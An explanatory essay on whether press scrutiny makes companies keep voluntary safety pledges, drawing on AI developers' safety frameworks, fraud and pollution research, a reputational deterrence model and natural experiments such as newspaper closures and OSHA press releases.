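# Press scrutiny and corporate safety pledges: when reporting makes companies keep voluntary commitments

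## What a voluntary safety pledge is and how it can be enforced

A voluntary safety pledge is a company's public promise about its own conduct on a matter of safety or public harm, made when no law requires it. Vaccine makers have promised to prove a vaccine safe in large trials before seeking approval, energy companies have promised to cut their emissions, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have promised to check models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Governments often ask for such promises. In 2023 the White House got fifteen AI companies to agree to a set of eight, and Apple signed a year later. The European Union's AI Pact, which prepares companies for the EU's AI law, has more than 230 signatories. The European Commission runs the pact and describes the companies' pledges as "not legally binding".

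A company that breaks a voluntary safety pledge usually faces no fine, though it may well face a newspaper story. In press scrutiny, reporters investigate whether a company does what it promised, publish what they find, and return to the subject later. It is hard to establish whether their stories make companies keep their word, partly because what an outsider can see varies so much from pledge to pledge.

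### Duties, contracts and codes

A voluntary pledge can become a legal duty. AI developers began publishing safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them, before any law required it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* now requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and comply with such a framework. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for a developer that fails to follow its own framework. The company still decides most of what its framework promises, and it may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

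A contract requires each party to give something. A company's pledge to the public normally has no second party, so if the company breaks it, a citizen has no contract to sue under. American courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a substantial loss as a result, but that exception does not cover a general pledge to provide a benefit.

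An industry code has several signatories and often someone who monitors their compliance. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) defines a code of conduct as rules that traders undertake to follow and that no law imposes, and a "code owner" as whoever drafts the rules or monitors compliance. Breaking a code can be illegal under the directive, but only if the trader has advertised that it follows the code, the breach is likely to sway an average consumer's decision, and the commitment is "firm" and "capable of being verified" rather than aspirational. The directive does not cover communication aimed at investors, so it may apply to a pledge on a package but not to the same pledge in an annual report.

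The environmental lawyer Pianpian Wang uses the OECD's definition of a unilateral pledge in *From Polluters to Protectors* (2023). Under this definition, the company itself sets the targets and decides how to run the programme and judge compliance. It excludes programmes that governments, industry groups or campaigners organise. That suits her subject, but this section is about what holds a company to its word, so the relevant test is whether a law required the promise. By that test, the White House commitments are as voluntary as any climate target.

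### What companies promise, and what outsiders can see

Some pledges name a measurable result and a date, such as net-zero emissions by 2040. Nobody can call that promise broken until 2040, and the company itself supplies the number to be compared with the target, so these pledges are harder to check than they look. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which member states have had to apply since September 27, 2026, addresses both problems. It requires a company that makes claims to consumers about its future environmental performance to have a public, realistic plan with time-bound targets, and an independent expert who regularly checks progress and whose findings consumers can read. Without such a plan and regular checks, a reporter has little evidence for judging a pledge for a decade or more.

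Other pledges describe a procedure. One of the White House commitments was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and that let anyone who copies them run it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen signatories on what they had published, and eleven got zero for weight security. Those eleven may have done nothing, or they may have built excellent defences and kept them secret, which would be reasonable. AI safety frameworks consist largely of conditional procedures, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, the developer takes a set step. To check such a commitment from outside, a reporter needs to know the test result as well as whether the developer took the step.

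A pledge to disclose is far simpler to check, because the company has only promised to publish something. All sixteen companies met the White House commitment to report what their models can do, and a reader could confirm that in an afternoon. Wang and colleagues point out that companies also like to advertise what their products can do. It is harder for a reader to confirm that the published account is complete.

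Another kind of pledge is a refusal, in which a company promises not to do something. If a company promises not to show advertisements to children, a single screenshot can prove a breach, although no number of clean checks can prove that the company kept its promise. Needing only one example helps reporters, but much less when the breach happens inside the company, out of public view. This is a problem for pause commitments, the promises in some safety frameworks to stop training or releasing a model if safeguards are inadequate. A breach during training would probably come to light only through an employee.

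A pledge's wording matters as much as its kind. The White House text included a commitment "to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine a news story reporting that a company had broken it. When two of the researchers scored the sixteen companies independently, they disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements and attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording.

### Formal and informal enforcement

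Formal enforcement is a penalty or order from a regulator or court. Its major advantage is that it can compel a company to act. Under the European Union's 2005 directive, a court or authority can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader does not provide it. A reporter can ask for the same evidence and report a refusal, but cannot compel the company to answer.

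Informal enforcement is the pressure that comes from losing reputation, staff, customers or investors. A company's reputational cost is what it expects to lose when a given audience learns of its conduct and believes the report. The pressure works only if this cost exceeds what the company would gain by breaking its pledge. Formal and informal enforcement reinforce each other because regulators follow the press. In the early 1990s, an official of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, reportedly said that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press.

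Reporters often contribute to this by spreading facts that somebody else established. The *Wall Street Journal* won a Pulitzer Prize for its 2006–07 series on companies that backdated stock options, giving executives' options an earlier date on which the share price had been lower. The investigation built on a 2005 study by Erik Lie, a finance professor, according to his employer, the University of Iowa (2021). Less often, reporters uncover facts that nobody had published. *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) separated these two activities and found that only original reporting gave investors new information.

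*How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2007) reports that, of 263 accounting frauds the SEC confirmed between 1987 and 2002, the press had alleged 75 before any official announcement, mostly by passing on analysts' research or lawsuits. Original analysis by reporters featured in just over a tenth of all 263 cases. Share prices fell by 12.6% on average after stories with new information and hardly moved after the others. Fraud is a crime and a broken pledge usually is not, so these figures apply only loosely to pledges. Share prices also react to what is new to investors, so a story that doesn't move them may still inform customers and employees, who do not read analysts' notes.

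Reporters can also test a product themselves, for instance by opening an account as a thirteen-year-old and recording what appears on the screen. This avoids relying on the company's own account, but it works only for promises about things the public can buy or use. Or they can question the company. A year after the first White House commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each one, and six replied. No one in government had set up any monitoring, and Wang and colleagues describe her article as the most comprehensive check before their own. Her article relied on what the companies chose to tell her, but published answers are still useful to later reporters because they give them a second, dated promise to check.

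Finally, they can follow up, for example with a retest, which repeats an earlier test to see whether the company made the fix it promised. Follow-up is probably the least glamorous of these activities, but without it nobody outside the company knows whether a correction lasted after the bad press ended.

### Five questions and five outcomes

A reader can put the same questions to any case in which a pledge met the press, whether the company makes drugs or chatbots:

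1. What exactly did the company promise?
2. What did reporters find, and did they come back?
3. What did the company do, and how soon?
4. Who else was pressing it?
5. Did the change last?

Newsroom accounts of a company's correction can easily overlook who else contributed to it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and concluded that detection "takes a village" of employees, media and industry regulators. If several parties usually contribute to exposing misconduct, several probably also contribute to the correction that follows.

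Each case has one of five outcomes. A pledge is *kept* when the company does what it promised on the original terms. It is *repaired* when the company breaks or neglects it and then fixes the failure. It is *rewritten* when the company replaces it with a weaker or more conditional version, and *withdrawn* when the company openly gives it up, as Anthropic did with its unilateral pause commitment in the third version of its safety framework. Rewriting and withdrawal are both walk-backs. A pledge is *silently dropped* when it disappears from company documents with no announcement and no reported outcome.

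In practice the last three overlap, because companies also rewrite commitments quietly. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes, a reader of the company's own account of the revision would not have learned of the change and its direction. Weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). The overall figure falls to 30% if merely mentioning the commitment or its general class counts as disclosure. In nine instances a developer altered a file's text but kept the same address or version label. An AI model did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the rows and spot-checked the rest. Repeat runs by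 the same model agreed well with one another, but no second human coded the texts.

A commitment missing from one policy may have moved to another, so Zhu had to check companion documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that a company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying the public text, or do the opposite, and that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders struggle to tell whether the company has learned something or weakened its commitment. A difference between two versions of a policy therefore gives a reporter a reason to question the company, but sometimes isn't enough to show that it broke a promise.

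### The problem of proof

If a newspaper reports in March that a company has broken a safety pledge and the company fixes the problem in April, the story may have caused the fix. The cause may also have been a lawsuit, a new executive, an unhappy customer or work that engineers had scheduled in January. The company has reason to misrepresent the story's influence, since it may understate it to avoid rewarding reporters or overstate it to look responsive.

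Richard Tofel, in *Issues Around Impact*, a white paper he wrote as president of the non-profit investigative newsroom ProPublica, concedes that journalists only partly control whether a story brings change and that chance often plays a large part. His examples concern government, but the mechanism would be the same in a company. In 2010 ProPublica and the broadcaster NPR reported that the Pentagon was failing to recognise brain injuries among American troops. NPR's programmes reached millions, but according to Tofel the Pentagon changed its policies only once *Stars and Stripes*, a military newspaper with about 300,000 daily readers, carried the stories, because senior officers read it closely. He concludes that reaching a few decision-makers matters more than reaching a large audience. That is plausible, but the evidence is the order of events, and by the time of the reprint the original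 reporting had also had more time to have an effect through Congress, veterans and the Pentagon's own doctors.

Press stories are also a biased sample, because reporters choose what to cover. Dyck and colleagues found that exposing fraud improves journalists' reputations mainly when the case is large. Pledges by famous companies will therefore be over-represented in any collection of press stories, and those companies may also have the most to lose from bad publicity. Miller's fraud sample has a related flaw, as CJR explains. It contains only frauds that the SEC pursued and announced, in some cases perhaps because a newspaper had reported them first. Nobody knows how many frauds both the press and the SEC missed, or how often reporters accused an honest firm.

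A count of cases could understate the influence of the press. If a company keeps a pledge because its lawyers fear a reporter's call, no news archive records the effect. Scorecards, in which outside researchers grade companies against their pledges, can also miss pledges that were kept. Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no public evidence, and they accept that a company could have kept its word without publishing anything. A count could also overstate the influence of the press, because newsrooms that rely on donations have an interest in publicising changes that followed their work, and stories that were followed by no change tend to be forgotten.

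If a company acts after press coverage, the timing alone is weak evidence that the coverage caused the action. The case is stronger if the company corrected the fault that reporters described but not a similar one they missed, or if rivals with the same fault and no coverage did nothing. Internal documents that surface in litigation can show what executives were worried about at the time. The strongest evidence comes from a natural experiment, a study that uses an event outside the company's control to separate cause from coincidence. For example, when a local newspaper closes for reasons unrelated to a nearby factory, researchers can see how the factory behaves without the paper's coverage. Such events are rare, however, and they usually provide evidence about emissions or accidents, which regulators count, more than about whether a firm kept a particular promise.

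## Why bad publicity might make a company keep its word

A company can lose a good deal by breaking a pledge that no court will enforce. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2006) includes that loss in a formula for when managers cheat shareholders. The formula builds on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which people offend when the gain exceeds the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it, and adds the loss of reputation to the punishment. The same reasoning applies to a manager tempted to drop a safety pledge.

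### The manager's sum

In their model, a manager refrains from an act if and only if

expected private benefit < sum over all audiences of (p × RC) + π × P

An audience is any group whose opinion matters to the manager, such as customers, employees or lenders. For each audience, p is the chance that it learns of the act and believes the report, and RC is the reputational cost with that audience. The last term is for formal enforcement, where π is the chance of enforcement and P is the penalty. For a voluntary pledge, this term is usually small but not always zero.

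In this fictional example, a company would gain $50 million by quietly breaking a safety pledge. The table shows its expected losses, in millions of dollars, with little press coverage and with sustained coverage.

| | Loss if it happens | Chance, little coverage | Expected loss | Chance, sustained coverage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 | 0.2 | 12 | 0.6 | 36 |
| Staff | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 0.9 | 18 |
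| Investors | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Regulators | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.15 | 30 |
| Total | | | 45 | | 89 |

Suppose a company expects to gain 50 by breaking a pledge. With little press coverage, it expects to lose 45, so it breaks the pledge. If it expects sustained coverage, the loss rises to 89 and it keeps the pledge. Then a rival prepares a competing product, and the gain from breaking the pledge rises to 100. The company breaks it, although the press is as attentive as before.

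Coverage adds nothing for the staff in this example, and could add at most 2, because nearly all of them already know. It adds most where a large audience knows little. The manager doesn't need to be sure a story will appear. If the gain from breaking the pledge is 50, a one-in-eight chance of sustained coverage is enough to make keeping it the better choice, but if the gain is 80, the chance has to be about four in five.

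The manager estimates everything in the formula beforehand. Once the act is done, whether the company reverses it depends on the actual consequences. Dyck and colleagues conclude that the influence of the press is most visible, though not necessarily greatest, where managers have underestimated it. They chose Russia around 2000 partly for this reason, since managers who had grown up with the Soviet press had little experience of hostile reporters. A collection of cases where companies broke a pledge and then corrected course is therefore a collection of cases where managers misjudged the consequences.

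### How a story changes the sum

A news story can raise every term on the right-hand side, most obviously p. Few customers will read a company's safety framework before they use its chatbot, because doing so takes more effort than it is worth to them personally. The economist Anthony Downs described this kind of "rational ignorance" in 1957. One reporter can read the document and tell all those customers what it says. They must also believe the report, so the outlet's credibility matters as well as its reach. Dyck and colleagues illustrate this by comparing an email from an unknown organisation accusing a professor of plagiarism with the same accusation in the *New York Times*. The outlet's readership matters too, because a company that is about to raise money will worry most about the papers its investors read.

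The tone of coverage affects how much it harms a reputation. In 2003 Richard Grasso, chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, lost his job after newspapers reported how much the exchange paid him. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, every director had voted for the pay, but many changed their minds once even the most pro-business newspapers condemned it. The directors had known the figure all along, so they were reacting to how it looked.

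The same case shows how a story can raise π. The SEC began asking the exchange about its pay practices after the *Wall Street Journal* published the news. Dyck and colleagues explain this by weighing what regulators gain and lose by doing nothing. They save effort and earn the company's gratitude, but their reputation suffers if the public learns that there was something to act on. Politicians similarly care about their reputation with voters, and sometimes about opinion abroad. Coverage can also raise P by influencing a jury or an official with discretion over the size of a fine.

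Bad publicity has the most effect when customers buy repeatedly and when the company needs a good reputation now, for instance to raise capital. The effect also depends on shared norms, so exposing an executive for neglecting shareholders does little in a country where few people think shareholders should come first. Publicity should help enforce pledges, since almost everyone disapproves of breaking a promise. But the audience also has to care about the subject, and a broken promise about the security of model weights probably angers fewer people than one about children's safety.

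Dyck and colleagues argue that managers often give in to environmental pressure because they personally dislike being portrayed as "the bad guys", even when giving in does nothing for shareholders. If so, a story that names an executive may put more pressure on a company to keep its word than one that names only the company.

### Campaigners and "private politics"

Reporters often get such stories from campaigners. The economist David Baron calls the contest between campaigners and companies "private politics", meaning that the parties do not rely on making or enforcing laws. His *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001) models an activist who wants a company to change its production practices and whose influence comes from the possibility of public support. But the parties often act "in the shadow of government", as Baron is quoted in Bastianutti's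 *Meeting with David Baron and introducing private politics* (2011), because a campaigner may also be able to turn to the state.

*Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) describes Shell UK's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform, in the North Sea. In April 1995 fourteen Greenpeace activists occupied the platform along with nine journalists, who broadcast by satellite. German television covered the occupation for three weeks, Shell's petrol sales in Germany fell by 20 to 30%, and in June Shell gave up the plan. An article in *Nature* then concluded that sinking the platform would probably have done little environmental harm. Greenpeace apologised for its estimate that the platform held 5,000 tons of oil sludge, where Shell had estimated about 100. Shell had broken no pledge, but the case shows a weakness in the mechanism, because p is the chance that an audience believes a report,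 whether or not the report is true.

Baron advises campaigners to choose a simple issue with a clear moral and a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. A maker of machine tools, which sells to other businesses, is much harder to pressure. By the same logic, press scrutiny probably works better on pledges made by consumer brands than by suppliers, and on pledges whose breach is easy to explain.

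Sales losses as large as those over Brent Spar seem to be unusual. *It's time to talk to the activists* (CorpComms Magazine, 2021) summarises research by Brayden King, a management professor, who found that one in four boycotts noticed by the national media wins some concession, although consumers rarely change what they buy. Companies that give way without losing sales are presumably protecting their reputation.

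Private politics may also have a drawback. McDonnell (2021), in *Do social movements improve corporate behavior?*, suggests that because campaigns against single companies are easier to run, they may weaken the persistent effort that broader regulation requires. In the formula, campaigners would then raise p but lower π.

Campaigners can use a company's earlier promises against it. In 1997 BP's chief executive called for action on climate change, and the company set a goal of cutting its carbon dioxide emissions by 10%. When it later sought permission to drill in an Arctic wildlife refuge, a Greenpeace campaigner told the *Wall Street Journal* that BP's green brand had encouraged the group to hold it to "the implicit promises they've made". In November 2002 BP left the lobbying group that was pressing to open the refuge. A pledge therefore makes later misconduct more damaging to a company's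 reputation, which gives the company a reason to keep it, but also gives other companies a reason not to make one.

### Fading attention

A company usually gets praise for a pledge on the day it announces it, while any criticism for breaking it comes later, when fewer people may be watching. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Downs described how public interest in social problems rises and falls in an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would cost and that some of them benefit from the problem. Interest then declines as people grow discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. In the last stage, which is long, the problem gets attention only now and then.

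Safety pledges fit this pattern well. Companies are likely to make them in the second stage, when everybody wants a solution, and to feel the expense in the third or fourth. Downs thought problems go through the cycle when they hurt only a minority, when the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when they are no longer exciting. The dangers that safety pledges address often meet all three conditions, at least until something goes wrong.

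Downs's own partial reply is that governments create agencies and programmes while interest is high, and these persist afterwards, so a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention than it did before. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this by coding 2,071 cases in which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. In policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, such as defence, welfare and education, activity after the peak decade was on average 66% higher than before it. This probably overstates the rise, because their first "decade" covers less than seven years and their last more than twelve. Reorganising an agency also does not necessarily make it effective.

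A wave of coverage of companies' pledges may leave behind a reporter who knows the subject, a group that publishes scorecards, and an archive of what each company said. These make the next story easier to write, even years later.

### Admissions, silence and vaguer promises

A company that admits breaking a pledge sets p to 1 for every audience at once, while one that hides the breach only risks discovery. In the fictional example with little coverage, and leaving the law aside, the expected reputational loss is 35 from hiding and 90 from admitting. The company is better off admitting the breach only if audiences are forgiving enough to reduce the loss from admission by more than three fifths. With sustained coverage, the expected loss from hiding rises to 59, and the necessary reduction falls to about a third. Press scrutiny therefore makes admission less damaging relative to hiding, but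 it is still damaging.

The threat of exposure can also make companies disclose less. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) modelled a company with two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The manager may not know the results, and can withhold them but cannot lie about them. An activist punishes any company that it catches publishing a success while hiding a failure. Under heavy pressure, a company with one success and one failure discloses both if outsiders expected it to do badly. If they expected it to do well but doubt that the manager knows the results, it publishes nothing, because silence does its reputation little harm.

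Lyon and Maxwell suggest that something like this happens in practice. They note that activists denounced BP, which often spoke about global warming, more than Exxon, which doubted it. The comparison is imperfect because Greenpeace and others launched a boycott of Exxon's petrol stations in 2001 over those doubts.

In the model, a manager can hide bad results by staying silent only while outsiders think that he or she may not know them. The surer outsiders are that the company measures its own performance, the more they treat silence as bad news, and if they are certain, the company discloses everything. A pledge to run safety tests is therefore useful to a reporter even without a promise to publish the results, because once everyone knows that the company ran the tests, a "no comment" suggests that the results were bad. Scandals can have a similar effect across an industry. After the *Exxon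 Valdez* oil spill in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports, according to research that Lyon and Maxwell cite. The extra space does not necessarily mean that the reports were more candid.

A cleverer response is to keep making promises but word them so loosely that nobody can prove a breach. Vagueness lowers p, because the company can always dispute the reporter's reading. According to *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026), explicitly false claims are relatively rare because of the legal risk, and in recent theory, managers can use vague language to reveal less. Loose reporting rules serve the same purpose. Lyon and Maxwell describe a voluntary US Department of Energy programme in which electric utilities reported cuts in greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2003 while their emissions rose. The programme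 let them report successful projects and leave out the company's total. Utilities outside the programme reduced their emissions over the same period.

Scrutiny may discourage selective disclosure or merely teach companies to do it better. Tom Lyon concludes in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely", which is compatible with both. Evidence for the first comes from a study of thousands of companies in 46 countries, summarised on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog. It found that scrutiny from civil society was a key influence on whether companies published flattering but minor environmental figures and left out the important ones. If anyone reads closely, a vague promise should also earn less praise than a firm one. A company that loosens a firm promise leaves two versions for a reporter to compare. Zhu found that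 AI developers were less likely to announce changes that weakened their promises than changes that strengthened them, which suggests that they expect the comparison to hurt them.

### Rivals

In the example, a race with a rival was enough to undo the effect of the press. The gain from breaking a pledge depends on what competitors do, because a company that alone bears the expense of a promise may lose customers to others that promised nothing. Competition also gives a company a respectable excuse for breaking its pledge, since it can say that restraint would hand the market to a less careful company.

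But a company's reputation also depends on how it compares with its rivals. Lee Edwards, an assistant to BP's chief executive, told Baron that petrol prices differ so little that customers choose partly by what they think of the company, so BP "might lose out" if it looked worse than its rivals. Reporters can use this by covering competitors side by side. Dyck and colleagues let the press influence only the right-hand side of the formula, the expected costs of breaking a pledge, but in a race it can also affect the left-hand side, the gain. If the company in the example believes that reporters will also hold its rival to its pledge, much of the extra gain from breaking its own disappears. If the gain falls from 100 to 50, expected costs of 89 are again enough to make the company keep its pledge.

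It is unclear whether competition generally makes companies behave worse. Bastianutti reports that one study found more socially responsible conduct in more competitive industries, which suggests that companies use it to stand out. Baron and his co-authors then controlled for unobserved differences between companies and found no effect. Both studies measured responsible conduct broadly, not whether companies kept a specific, expensive promise while a rival was catching up.

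### What reporters gain and pay

So far the press has appeared as a fixed amount of coverage, but newsrooms have costs and benefits as well. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, built these into a model of AI developers, users, regulators and commentators. A commentator can pay to investigate a developer and be sure of a correct verdict, or can guess for nothing. A correct verdict brings a reward in reputation and a wrong one brings a penalty. It follows from their payoffs that investigating is worthwhile only if

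chance that a guess is wrong × (reward + penalty) > cost of investigating

A commentator does better to guess than to investigate when guesses are usually right or readers forget the wrong ones. If users ignore the recommendations altogether, the commentator gains nothing by investigating.

Readers also have incentives. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates AI developers, who choose whether to make safe products, and users, who can always adopt a product, never adopt it, or follow one of two news outlets. A good outlet charges for its advice and is right 90% of the time, while a free one guesses at random. More successful strategies spread. When most users follow the good outlet, unsafe developers lose their market and safe products take over. But then the advice seems unnecessary, so users stop paying for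 it and adopt everything, and unsafe developers return to exploit them. This revives demand for good reporting, and the cycle repeats.

The cycles are the more hopeful outcome. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the model from more than a million starting points, and 38.6% of them led to a state in which every product was unsafe and nobody adopted any. The system could escape that state in a version with small populations and occasional random changes of strategy. The model covers only harm to the people who use a product, but many AI safety pledges concern harm to everyone else, and users have less reason to pay for news about that.

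Since investigation is expensive, reporters welcome anyone who does it for them. William Browder's investment fund, the Hermitage Fund, exposed abuses at Russian companies in which it held shares, and he said the press often could not afford the research. By October 2000 his staff had documented abuses at the gas company Gazprom in a 41-page presentation with sources. At first he gave one reporter a whole story, and often nothing came of it. Later he gave out a small piece and warned that another journalist would get it in three days. He also filed 32 lawsuits and lost 31, but the suits generated news, and a journalist who reports an allegation made in court runs no risk of a libel claim. This mattered because many Russian businessmen responded to bad press by suing journalists in London. Dyck and colleagues found that foreign press coverage made companies more likely to reverse such abuses,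 but the abuses covered were ones that a shareholder had paid to document. There may be no one to document a broken safety pledge unless a campaign group, a competitor or an unhappy employee takes on the work.

A reporter who covers one company for years also needs its cooperation, and the company can stop giving interviews, offering early access to products and returning calls. Economists call the resulting exchange of favours a quid pro quo between journalists and sources. This pressure probably affects a specialist more than a general reporter who will never need the company again, although the specialist is the one who would notice that a pledge had changed.

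Advertising makes newspapers depend more directly on the companies they cover. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* examines how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls are a good test because readers want to know about them and manufacturers don't want the publicity. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Publishers that license their articles to AI companies now have a similar reason to cover those companies leniently.

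## Experiments and natural experiments on publicity and company conduct

Companies that behave badly attract reporters, so a simple comparison would find that companies with bad press behave worse than others. To measure the effect of coverage, researchers need it to vary for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct. They have found such variation in the closure of local newspapers, an American safety agency's internal rule about press releases, and the shareholdings of an investment fund in Russia. In China, a team created it by assigning factories at random. The results leave little doubt that publicity can change what companies do. They are weaker evidence about voluntary pledges, because nearly all the conduct studied either broke a law or cheated shareholders.

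### When a newspaper closes

Local newspapers closed at different times in many parts of the United States between 2003 and 2015. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) used these closures as a natural experiment in *When the local newspaper leaves town*. They collected 26,450 violations of federal rules that agencies had punished between 2000 and 2017, at 10,647 facilities of 1,383 listed companies. The rules covered workplace safety, pollution, discrimination, securities fraud and other matters. They compared the change in violations at facilities near a closed paper with the change over the same period at facilities that had lost no paper, some of which belonged to the same companies. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2% relative to the other facilities.

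Newspapers often close because the local economy is weak, which might also lead factories to commit more violations. But a weak economy should affect every facility in a county, and the increase in violations came mainly from large companies and from companies that the local press had covered heavily. It also came mainly from counties with a single newspaper, where no other paper could take over the coverage. Heese and colleagues tested this further using the spread of Craigslist, a classified-advertising website that took revenue from newspapers as it expanded across the country. Closures that its arrival made more likely led to more violations too, and Craigslist probably did not affect violations in any other way.

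The data include only violations that an agency detected and punished. If agencies get some of their leads from local papers, a paper's closure hides some violations and the true increase is larger than measured. Penalties rose much more than the number of violations, which suggests that violations became more serious rather than much more common. Facilities also released more toxic substances after a closure. Such releases are often legal, so this finding is the most relevant to voluntary pledges.

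There were good reasons to expect no effect. Local papers earn about 60% of their revenue from advertising, much of it from local firms. Many of their readers work for those firms, and the papers employ few reporters. Earlier research that Heese and colleagues cite found that local papers cover local companies too favorably. Even a timid paper may restrain a company, though, if managers think that it would report a serious breach or that a national paper would pick up the story. Comparing places with and without a paper captures this influence, which a count of published stories would miss. The average effect on the number of violations is small, but most of the facilities had probably never been the subject of a critical article.

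### When a neighbour gets bad press

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts each year inspect fewer than 1% of the eight million workplaces they cover. In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection ended in penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three regions. It did not announce the threshold publicly. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. When OSHA penalised a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, the *Gainesville Times* ran the story on the day of the release.

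Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold for publicizing penalties to measure how publicity about one workplace affects others nearby. Workplaces with penalties of $41,000 and $39,000 are much alike, and chance, such as how strict the inspector was, helps determine which side of the threshold each falls on. If neighbours of workplaces just above the threshold later behave better than neighbours of those just below it, publicity is the likely reason.

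OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely. Johnson's 2017 draft shows that crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Later inspections of workplaces in the same sector and within five kilometres found 0.45 fewer violations if the original penalty was just above the threshold. Because crossing it produced an extra release in only about a quarter of cases, the effect of a release itself must be about four times as large:

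0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Neighbours of workplaces just below the threshold averaged 2.36 violations, so a press release cut violations by about 73%. The effect shrank with distance, to about 36% within ten kilometres and 30% within fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Workplaces in other sectors did not change, even next door. The improvement appeared at once and lasted for the three years that Johnson followed.

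Some checks make these results more convincing. When Johnson repeated the analysis with false thresholds, the effect vanished. Two OSHA regions had already used the $40,000 rule for years before 2009, and in that period he found an effect only there. He also looked at inspections that follow a death or the hospitalisation of several workers, because inspectors have discretion over what counts as a violation but can't easily overlook a death. In the three years after a penalty just above the threshold, there were 0.13 fewer such inspections among the neighbours, a fall of 47%. Serious accidents are rare, however, so this estimate is less certain than the one for violations.

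Johnson compares the effect of a press release with that of OSHA inspections. Earlier research had found that an inspection leads to 28 to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. In the draft, he estimated that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to match one release, and in the published article he estimated 210. The lower figure left out effects on workplaces that OSHA never inspected or that were more than five kilometres away, and he called it a likely underestimate. Both figures depend on an effect he calculated by multiplying a smaller difference by four, which also multiplies any error in it.

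*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that the releases had a stronger effect where local outlets covered them. But the reporters were passing on facts that a government inspector had already established, including a dollar figure, so readers had little reason to doubt them and the company had little room to dispute them. When a reporter finds on her own that a company has broken a safety pledge, she has no official finding to rely on, and her report is easier to doubt or dispute.

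### The same complaint in private and in public

Since 2013, China has required regulators to publish hourly emissions data from the country's largest polluters, so anyone can check whether a plant is exceeding its limits. Publishing the data was evidently not enough to keep all the plants within their limits, since more than a third of those monitored exceeded them at least once in 2019.

Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, tested whether complaints would help. They randomly assigned one seventh of all 24,620 monitored plants to no complaints, five sevenths to private complaints and one seventh to public complaints. From May to December 2020, a volunteer complained whenever a plant in either complaint group exceeded a limit, but at most once a week per plant. Private complaints went to the local environmental bureau by direct message,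 website or hotline, or to the plant by telephone. Public complaints were posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, that tagged the bureau's official account. The wording was almost the same, so any difference between the two groups should come from publicity.

In the 2022 working paper, plants that received no complaints exceeded a limit on about 0.94% of days. Private complaints reduced that rate by 24% and public complaints by 62%. Public complaints also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2%, while the effect of private complaints on emissions was too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between public and private complaints is probably the cleanest measurement of the effect of publicity in this literature, because both kinds of complaint had the same sender, facts and wording.

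A second lottery tested whether drawing more attention to a complaint changes how regulators respond. The researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten "likes" and shares to half of the public Weibo posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to the boosted posts and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant. Since ten likes is a very small audience, the officials were presumably reacting to the possibility of a larger one. Some told the researchers that several bureau directors had lost their jobs because of public unrest over pollution.

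The plants could also comply cheaply. On visits with inspectors, the researchers saw that nearly all large polluters already had the necessary equipment and sometimes switched it off to save energy. Turning it back on costs much less than delaying a product or rebuilding a factory. In the deterrence formula, the gain from misconduct was small, so a modest rise in the expected loss could outweigh it.

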